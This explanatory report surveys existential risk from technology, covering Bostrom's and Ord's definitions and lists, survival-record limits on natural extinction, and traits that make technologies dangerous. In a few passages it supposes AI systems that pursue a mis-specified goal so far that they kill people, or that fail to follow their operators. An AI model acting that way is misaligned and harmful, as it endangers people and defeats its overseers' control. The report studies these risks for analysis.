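# Existential Risk from Advanced Technologies That Are Disastrous if Badly Designed or Controlled

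## What counts as an existential risk, and which technologies are on the list?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Natural existential risks include large asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Most people who study the subject worry more about technology, namely nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, artificial intelligence (AI), and some machines that nobody has built yet. They call risks that arise from human activity anthropogenic.

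Atomic scientists were warning about the dangers of nuclear weapons soon after 1945, but the term "existential risk" came later, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used it for any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to the "premature" extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

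The definition includes "premature" because humanity will die out eventually. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe makes this inevitable, and that an ending nobody could have avoided has no bearing on any decision. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" because Bostrom would not count it as a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved, or altered themselves, until they no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*.

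### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Extinction risk is the kind of existential risk in which no humans survive, such as if an engineered virus killed everyone. Greaves describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which a nuclear war leaves a small population living at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also includes an inescapable dystopia, but excludes a new dark age, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from it.

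A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, from which humanity might still recover. One example is a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which Bostrom judged in 2002 would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. It is unclear how much harm an event must cause to qualify. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes Covid-19 as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, which leaves open whether it was one.

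The upper edge is also hard to apply, because it depends on permanence, which nobody can observe at the time. Suppose a regime uses AI to take over the world. Greaves notes that if an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living under the regime cannot know whether they have been through one, because the regime might fall in ten years. The same definition would also count helping somebody across the road as an existential catastrophe if, through a long chain of altered meetings and births, it led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, meaning the value one could reasonably expect given the available evidence. She thinks a definition based on lost potential, such as Ord's, is equivalent if "potential" is defined carefully enough.

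### Bostrom's dimensions and classes

Bostrom describes the size of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is how many people the disaster would affect. Severity, which he called intensity in 2002, is how badly it would affect them. Probability is how likely the disaster is, on the best current judgement.

His first grid sorted risks by scope and severity. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and the terminal risks are the existential ones. For one person, terminal outcomes include a life sentence in prison and permanent severe brain damage as well as death. A permanent worldwide tyranny is roughly the same idea applied to everybody.

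In 2013 he extended the scale of scope to cover time. He redefined existential risks as those that are both "pan-generational", affecting all or almost all future generations, and "crushing", causing death or a permanent and drastic drop in the quality of life.

Probability here means subjective probability, a degree of belief given the evidence, which researchers use where they have no record of past cases to count. A technology can therefore pose an existential risk at the time even if the disaster is later found to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, some of the people building the bomb were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not yet rule the disaster out. He later gives the example of a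 cave that may contain a hungry lion. Someone outside who cannot tell whether the lion is there has a reason to keep out, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

The four classes that Bostrom proposed in 2013 all refer to what he calls technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible at all. They are:

- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
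- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity gets there, but in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved and that nobody can put right.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity gets there in good shape and later loses its prospects for good.

Stagnation could follow a collapse of civilisation, but only if something stopped the survivors from rebuilding. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that they might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations would already have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach. Progress might instead level off, for instance under a stable world regime that blocked new technology. He also considers an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. This would need a peculiar cause, one that could bring down civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, whatever each new civilisation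 learned from the last.

Bostrom's example of flawed realisation is a future in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience. Such a world could be enormously rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Flawed realisation also includes a good start that later goes bad, for example if humanity split permanently into rival factions. Subsequent ruination is on the list mainly for completeness. Hostile extraterrestrials might cause it, and Bostrom says we can do nothing about it now beyond avoiding the other three kinds of risk.

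Calling a future "flawed" or "ruined" requires a judgement about what is good, as Bostrom acknowledges, while whether humanity has died out or stagnated is a question of fact. Some of these judgements are easy, since hardly anyone would defend a future in which a few people live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology stands unused. Others are much harder. Critics such as Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to go beyond present human nature. Most people alive today may not share that ideal. The objection has less force against the technologies in the rest of the literature, since a pandemic that killed everyone, for example, would be an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions.

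### Design failure, control failure and misuse

A technology could bring about such an outcome by accident or because somebody wanted it to, and accidents themselves differ a good deal.

In a design failure, a technology causes harm by doing something its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human intellect, to solve a mathematical problem. Because its programmers mistakenly made a subgoal its overriding goal, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked.

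A control failure happens when makers or owners cannot contain, stop or restrict what they have, as when a virus escapes from a research laboratory. Pathogens have escaped from labs before, and Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, that the record is much worse than people realise. Misuse is deliberate harm, as when a terrorist group makes and releases a virus.

Real cases rarely fit just one of these categories. Around 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control in mice accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, which was a design failure. They then published the work openly, where someone planning misuse could read it. Nuclear weapons combine the categories on a larger scale. Engineers can run a reactor that has no chance of destroying the planet, but Bostrom observes that in practice nuclear technology also led to weapons,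 an arms race, and then large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which created the chance of a war that nobody meant to start. A government may even make its own weapons somewhat risky on purpose, because a threat that could get out of control frightens an opponent more.

Ord recounts an episode that is harder still to classify. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships were dropping warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented, without authorisation from Moscow, but the commander of the flotilla, who happened to be on board, refused. Had the crew fired, the torpedo would presumably have worked as designed and a man would have launched it deliberately, but the government that owned it would have lost control of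 it.

With AI, the overlap also makes it unclear what a given warning covers. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a researcher writing as MichaelA lists the possibilities. A system might not try to do what its operators want. It might try but make a catastrophic mistake, or it might faithfully obey a malicious operator. It might serve the values people profess rather than those they would hold after reflection. It might also do its job but upset something else, such as the balance between nuclear powers. MichaelA could not tell which of these Ord meant to include under "unaligned AI". The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because better security for a laboratory or computer does not stop an owner with bad intentions.

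### How the list has changed

Bostrom's 2002 article lists eleven "bangs", his term for disasters that end intelligent life on Earth fairly suddenly. He ranked them roughly by how probable he thought they were, and offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was first on Bostrom's list. A malicious person might release bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter into the environment. Nuclear war was second. The third risk was that we live in a computer simulation and it gets shut down. Bostrom knew this would look frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out without refuting it. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered pathogen fifth, an accident with self-copying robots sixth, and "something unforeseen" seventh. Physics disasters,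 such as a particle accelerator experiment that creates a small black hole, were eighth. The last three were natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming. He left out supervolcanoes and the loss of biodiversity because he thought they were too unlikely to cause an existential disaster.

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) is a chapter written for the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser. It has one section on engineered pathogens and one on AI. Nuclear weapons appear as the precedent, the first technology that could have destroyed most or all of the world's population. The chapter has no section on nanotechnology, although a year earlier Bostrom had named nanotechnology, biotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant risk.

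The chapter adds geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate or other large-scale features. A case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes pumping sulphate particles into the high atmosphere to cool the Earth. They worry about unforeseen effects, and about sudden, catastrophic warming if the pumping stopped. A single country, or even a rich individual, could in principle start such a project.

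By 2020 Ord had a much fuller list. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he gives one chapter to natural risks (asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions, stellar explosions), one to nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage, and one to future risks, chiefly engineered pandemics and AI. The list again included supervolcanoes and, in effect, biodiversity loss, as part of environmental damage. Climate change, which had been at the bottom of Bostrom's ranking, now had its own entry. Ord moved nanotechnology into a group of "other" anthropogenic risks, along with dystopias, radical scientific experiments, aliens, and microbes that a space mission might bring back from another planet.

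That was probably a demotion for nanotechnology, but Ord rated the existential risk from the group well above that from nuclear war or climate change. MichaelA found this surprising and inferred that at least some members of the group must worry Ord a great deal, perhaps dystopias and nanotechnology.

Publications from 2025 on human extinction still cover nuclear war, climate and ecological damage, biological agents and AI. Nanotechnology, now usually called "atomically precise manufacturing", is mentioned briefly among technologies that do not exist yet. The main addition is mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them.

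| Threat | 2002: sudden extinctions | 2014: emerging technologies | 2020: all existential risks | 2025: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | First (misuse) and sixth (accident) | No section | One of the "other" risks | Brief mention |
| Nuclear war | Second | Precedent only | Own entry | Own entry |
| Simulation shutdown | Third | Absent | No entry | Absent |
| AI | Fourth | Own section | Own entry | Own entry |
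| Engineered pathogens | Fifth | Own section | Own entry | Own entry, now with mirror bacteria |
| Physics experiments | Eighth | No section | One of the "other" risks | Short entry |
| Climate change | Eleventh | Only as a reason for geoengineering | Own entry | Own entry |
| Geoengineering | Absent | Case study | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |

Some of the changes between lists reflect their different purposes. Beckstead and Ord's chapter was about emerging technologies and written for a government adviser, so simulation shutdown was outside its scope, and the omission is little evidence that anyone had refuted the idea. Ord's topic included permanent dystopias, which a list of sudden extinctions would leave out. The decline of nanotechnology is harder to explain this way, since it is an emerging technology and would have fit Beckstead and Ord's chapter. AI and engineered pathogens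 are the only two future technologies that are prominent in every list.

Researchers have also criticized how such lists are made. Jehn and colleagues describe the early work as assessing one large hazard at a time, with *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples. Later researchers found this too simple. Drawing on disaster studies, they also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they would respond. On this approach, a nuclear war that left survivors might still greatly increase the risk of extinction, because the survivors would be poorly equipped to handle whatever came next.

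### Who does the research

To measure the field, Jehn and colleagues also searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research literature, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by how much their reference lists overlapped and removed groups that used the terms in another sense, such as the risk that an illness poses to a patient. The selection they reviewed contained 1,105 documents.

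The ten remaining clusters cover foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies. AI has the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when the number of papers on pandemics rose but the numbers on other topics stayed flat or fell. Jehn and colleagues suspect that Covid-19 drew researchers away from their usual subjects.

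Nuclear war has no cluster, which surprised the researchers, given how long scientists have studied it. The search terms may be part of the reason. A physicist who models the smoke from burning cities might not use the phrase "existential risk", and the count would then miss the paper. So the figures describe the people who use this vocabulary and are a poor guide to how much is known about each danger.

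Those people are a fairly narrow group. Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60% of the publications. Judging by first names, about three quarters of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten work at a handful of organisations, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster. Another was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Bostrom directed it and Ord was on its staff, so the agreement about AI and engineered pathogens in the lists of 2002, 2014 and 2020 is partly agreement between colleagues.

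## Why do researchers worry more about new technology than about nature?

Humans have lived through about 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and epidemics, but only about eighty years with nuclear weapons. Much of the case for worrying more about technology than about nature rests on that difference.

### The survival record

If nature has the same chance p of wiping out humanity in every century, the chance of surviving one century is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)^n. Over enough centuries, even a small p makes survival unlikely.

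*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. Beckstead and Ord argue that if the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, we would have been unlikely to survive this long. The probability works out at about 1.8%. They repeat the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that lasted about 18,000 centuries. If its risk were 1 in 5,000 per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been about 2.7%. Beckstead and Ord give "less than 2%" for both species, but the error makes little difference to their argument. Either these species were very lucky or natural extinction is less likely than the assumed figures. *Homo erectus* did eventually die out, so its record suggests that the risk is low but not zero.

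Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made the argument more precise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and asked how high μ could be before survival as long as ours became implausible. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they are almost certain that the true risk is lower. A less strict test excludes any rate that would have given us less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, which lowers the ceiling to 1 in 87,000. The same test gives a ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year when applied to the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old and includes our species and extinct ones such as *Homo erectus*.

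Over a century, the three ceilings are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. The true risk could be much smaller than any of them. The lowest ceiling is the least reliable, because one-in-ten events are not very surprising and because a genus can survive the loss of most of its species. One fossil-based estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammal species is about 1 in 560,000 a year, or 1 in 5,600 a century, which is slightly above that ceiling, though other estimates are lower.

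The method needs no list of hazards. It covers every natural danger that our ancestors faced, including any that scientists have yet to discover.

### Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars

Evidence on particular hazards supports the same conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often each hazard occurs, and the last column below shows them as a chance per century.

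| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged lava flow) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
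| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances that each event happens. The chance that it causes human extinction is lower, in some cases far lower. Some researchers doubt that a 1 km asteroid would cause even a global catastrophe. If the higher estimate for supervolcanoes is right, *Homo sapiens* has already survived about a dozen such eruptions.

The largest of these eruptions was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some scientists once thought it nearly wiped out humanity, but later evidence makes this less likely. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) also cites a climate model in which the parts of Africa where humans lived cooled by less than 4°C.

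Technology has done more to reduce the danger from asteroids than from any other natural hazard. Baum reports that astronomers have found more than 90% of the large asteroids near Earth and that none of these is on course to hit us. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. Of these, 2,221 have some chance of hitting Earth, usually a very low one. Deflection is also becoming realistic. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A European probe reached the pair in November 2026 and photographed a crater the size of a stadium.

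Nobody can yet do anything about an exploding star, but dangerous ones are so rare that this hardly affects the total.

### Could survivors be misled by their own survival?

Scientists can study their species' past only if it has survived, so they will always find an unbroken record of survival, however dangerous that past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

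For example, suppose twenty inhabited planets each have a 1 in 2 chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. On average, ten planets have no eruption, and life survives on one of the other ten. Of the eleven planets with anyone left to study the past, only one has had an eruption. The observed frequency is therefore 1 in 11, although the true chance was 5.5 times higher.

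Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this effect could distort their ceilings. Humans had to develop abilities such as language, writing and science before they could study their own past, and the team modelled the time this takes in four ways. In the simplest model, the change happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose it takes a million years on average, while a species like ours lasts only 1,000. Most such species die out first. The few that succeed do so unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, so their scientists look back on a much shorter history than our 200,000 years. Even in the worst case under this model, the ceiling rises only from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

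The ceilings fail if science always takes a fixed time to appear, such as 200,000 years, because all scientists would then find that their species had survived at least that long. They also weaken if science needs so many separate steps that an early start is almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find both ideas implausible. If extinction struck every 10,000 years on average, a species would have about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (they give 1 in 200 million). They think it would be overconfident to call an early start to science even less likely than that. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

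*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids the problem by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom infer, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a habitable planet less than once in a billion years. Their result does not cover disasters that would kill all humans but spare other life.

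Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the survival record needs no correction. In the example of the twenty planets, a planet has an 11 in 20 chance of surviving each period, and so about a 1 in 156,000 chance of surviving twenty periods. Anyone whose planet has survived that long should suspect that eruptions there are rare. The record would understate the danger on a dangerous planet, but long survival is also evidence of living on a safe one, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. A Martian who had never been at risk could study Earth's history and conclude that its extinction rate was low, and Thomas sees no reason why a human with the same facts should conclude anything else.

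If he is right, the original upper limits still hold, even if science takes a fixed time to develop. His argument depends on a contested view about how people should treat their own existence as evidence. But the disagreement matters little in practice unless science needed almost all of our history to develop.

### A more fragile civilisation

Baum instead objects that p may have changed. He accepts that natural hazards have probably been fairly constant over human history, but the people exposed to them now depend on power grids, satellites and global trade.

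Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often one that strong occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. These storms did no harm for nearly all of human history, so we can't infer from early humans' survival what one would do to a modern electricity network. Economists have estimated that the damage could reach trillions of dollars. Baum notes that existing studies do not suggest that civilisation would collapse, though nobody has examined the question directly.

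A disease that would once have killed only an isolated band of hunter-gatherers, leaving no trace for archaeologists, might now spread worldwide through air travel. Even a small asteroid could do enormous damage if a government mistook the explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor prompted some kind of military reaction.

He also objects to the focus on extinction. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and its present global form is much younger, so the other 190,000 years provide no evidence about how easily it could collapse. Disasters that might cause a collapse are presumably more common than ones that would kill everybody. Whether this matters for existential risk depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord think they very probably would, while Baum and several co-authors were less optimistic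 in a 2019 paper.

Baum is persuasive about global catastrophes, and he shows that planners should not ignore solar storms just because early humans survived them. His case is weaker for extinction, because modern humans are more numerous and widespread than their ancestors and have medicine and telescopes, so some natural risks have probably fallen. He does not calculate the size of the risks he describes, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

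Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered part of the problem. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. For that to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using their highest upper limit for that risk, or by at least 870, using their lowest. Most of the danger would then come from the way people live now, so it would be odd to call it natural. Baum would largely agree, since he suggests abandoning the distinction between natural and human-caused risks. He recommends making civilisation more resilient, which would help against both.

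### What the years since 1945 can show

Humanity has no long record of surviving a new technology, as it does with natural hazards. Our ancestors' survival of volcanic eruptions is irrelevant to whether we can survive nuclear weapons, which had existed for only 81 years by December 2026.

Nuclear weapons have not existed long enough for our survival to be reassuring. If they had carried a 1 in 100 risk of causing extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance would have been 92%, and at one in a million, almost 100%. Our survival is therefore only weak evidence for one of these figures over another, although they imply very different futures. The ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year for the genus *Homo* is the risk at which the chance of surviving this long would be one in ten. The same test gives a ceiling of about 1 in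 35 a year for nuclear weapons, and at that rate extinction within a century would be more than 90% likely.

The short record doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Baum describes a rule that estimates the yearly chance of a failure that has never happened as 1 divided by three times the number of years without one. It gives about 2 in a million for the 200,000 years of human history and about 4 in 1,000 for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. But the rule uses only the length of the record, so it would give the same estimate for anything invented in 1945, however harmless.

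John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. Kennedy's lower figure would then put the extinction risk in 1962 at about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest of their three ceilings for natural risk. Both inputs are guesses, and 1962 was an exceptional year. If every other year since 1945 had carried no risk, the average annual risk would be about 1 in 240,000, which is above their lowest ceiling but below the other two.

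The period also provides little evidence about technologies that came later. For example, we cannot judge how safe an engineered virus would be from eighty years without a nuclear war. Natural hazards have stayed roughly constant for long enough to make an average meaningful, but engineers keep changing what weapons, laboratories and computers can do.

### Does a missing record mean a high risk?

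A sceptic can reply that having no record of safety is different from having a record of danger. People have introduced thousands of new technologies without destroying themselves, and the results have mostly been good. Beckstead and Ord themselves note that British incomes rose more than sevenfold over about 150 years and that life expectancy doubled from 40 to 80. Those figures reflect the harm from industrial accidents and other side effects.

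The lack of data also makes it easy to be badly wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal contrasts estimating the population of Tanzania with estimating the chance that bioterrorism will cause human extinction by 2050. Most people know enough to rule out absurd answers about Tanzania, but the extinction question has no such natural limits, so two people's answers could differ by many orders of magnitude.

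Bostrom concedes that most of the risk may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" with no precise probabilities, but he argues that a risk can be hard to measure without being negligible. The good record of past technology is only limited reassurance, because people can learn from ordinary accidents, which show up in statistics, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

The sceptic is right that ignorance alone cannot make a risk high. But ranking nature above technology requires confidence that human-made risks are very small. If the lowest upper bound on natural extinction risk is correct, all new technologies together would need to have less than a 1 in 8,700 chance of causing extinction over a century. Such confidence seems hard to justify for machines and organisms that do not exist yet.

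This reasoning has spread beyond philosophy departments. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh said that the most significant extinction risks are now caused by humans, but warned that nobody can calculate their probabilities as an insurer would. Comparing them with natural risks does not establish those probabilities either. A human-made risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would be more than eight times the lowest upper bound on natural extinction risk, and humanity would still have a 99.9% chance of avoiding it.

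## What makes a technology disastrous if it is badly designed or controlled?

Engineers often make mistakes, but the damage usually stays local. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), American scientists in 1954 expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two forms of lithium would contribute, but the other contributed even more, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the disaster did not spread around the world, and the scientists could correct their theory before the next test.

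### Seven dangerous properties

A similar mistake could be far worse in a technology whose effects reach the whole planet. Cooling the Earth with sulphate particles is designed to have such effects. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in their case study for Beckstead and Ord's chapter, compare it to putting all our eggs in one basket. They think the comparison also applies to synthetic biology and AI, because their use is unlikely to stay within one country's borders. By contrast, even a nuclear reactor accident like Chernobyl does most of its harm in one region.

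Some technologies can also copy themselves or act independently. A virus makes its own copies, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes once and anyone who wants more destruction needs more bombs. If 3,000 people catch a virus and every infected person infects five others, the seventh round of new infections will include about 234 million people. AI systems can act without further instructions, including in ways their makers did not intend.

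It also matters whether people can undo the harm. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damaged the ozone layer worldwide. But the damage built up slowly, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. Governments could not withdraw a contagious virus in this way once it had spread.

People usually make technology safer by trial and error, as car makers did by learning from crashes. The builders of the first atomic bomb could not use trial and error to find out whether it would ignite the atmosphere, so they relied on calculations. A 1946 report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect ignition, but still recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the physicists' big mistake was about the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb test and not about the atmosphere.

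A technology is harder to control if it is cheap and the knowledge needed to make it spreads easily. Nuclear weapons are neither cheap nor easy to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, at more than $20 billion in 2023 money, but calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. A bomb is expensive mainly because of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. Engineering a virus takes much simpler equipment and much less knowledge.

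A technology is more dangerous when more people have access to it, because any one of them could cause a disaster. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 people it is over 99%. The person responsible need not be malicious. If well-meaning scientists disagree about whether a discovery is safe to publish, the most optimistic one can publish it even if the others would not. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

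Competition can then push people to use a technology before they know it is safe. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. He sees the same danger in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Sulphate cooling creates less of this pressure because governments can choose not to use it.

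The last property is that attack is easier than defence, as it is with nuclear missiles, since nobody has a reliable way to stop a large attack. Ordinary armies lack this property. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, cite an old rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defenders' strength at the point where they try to break through.

The ratings below are rough, especially for AI and engineered pathogens, because the most dangerous versions do not exist yet.

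| Property | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI | Sulphate cooling | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the whole planet | In a large war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies itself or acts independently | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hard to undo | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Partly | No |
| Little room for trial and error | In a large war | For the worst strains | For the most capable systems | Partly | No |
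| Attack easier than defence | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| Cheap and easy to spread | No | Increasingly | Costly to develop, cheap to copy | Within reach of one country | Yes |
| Competition rewards haste | Yes | Less clearly | Yes | Little | Little |

CFCs were cheap and reached the whole planet, yet governments phased them out, so a technology probably needs several of these properties to threaten civilisation. Engineered pathogens and AI have the most of them, which may be why they are prominent on lists of existential risks.

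### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Strategists often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a single ratio can mislead, because the balance may change as both sides spend more.

One example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders independently find and repair D. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N flaws to exploit. In a program with ten flaws, this is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and zero if each finds all ten. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they mostly find different flaws, but eventually helps the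 defenders, because they have already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

An army guarding a border benefits in the same way once it has enough soldiers to leave no gaps. This works only if defenders can cover every weak point and if full cover stops an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, and they leave pathogens to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This seems plausible, since vaccinating eight billion people takes longer than issuing a software update.

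Even good defences do not help people who lack the money or staff to use them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), drawing on *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), notes that organisations with small budgets and old computer systems may be unable to adopt AI defences while facing attackers who use AI.

A larger advantage for attackers is not always worse. In the model behind *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they pay for large arsenals to deter attacks and any wars are still large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. This offers little reassurance about a virus that could kill billions of people in one release.

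Where defence fails, the threat of retaliation may still prevent an attack. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither could expect to attack and go unpunished. But the threat deters only an attacker who can be identified and who wants to survive.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. We also cannot put a ball back, because "we cannot un-invent".

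To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. Suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had realised that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He could not have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret, and somebody else would have discovered it eventually. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

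The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom's claim is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilisation that first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features of the present world:

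- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

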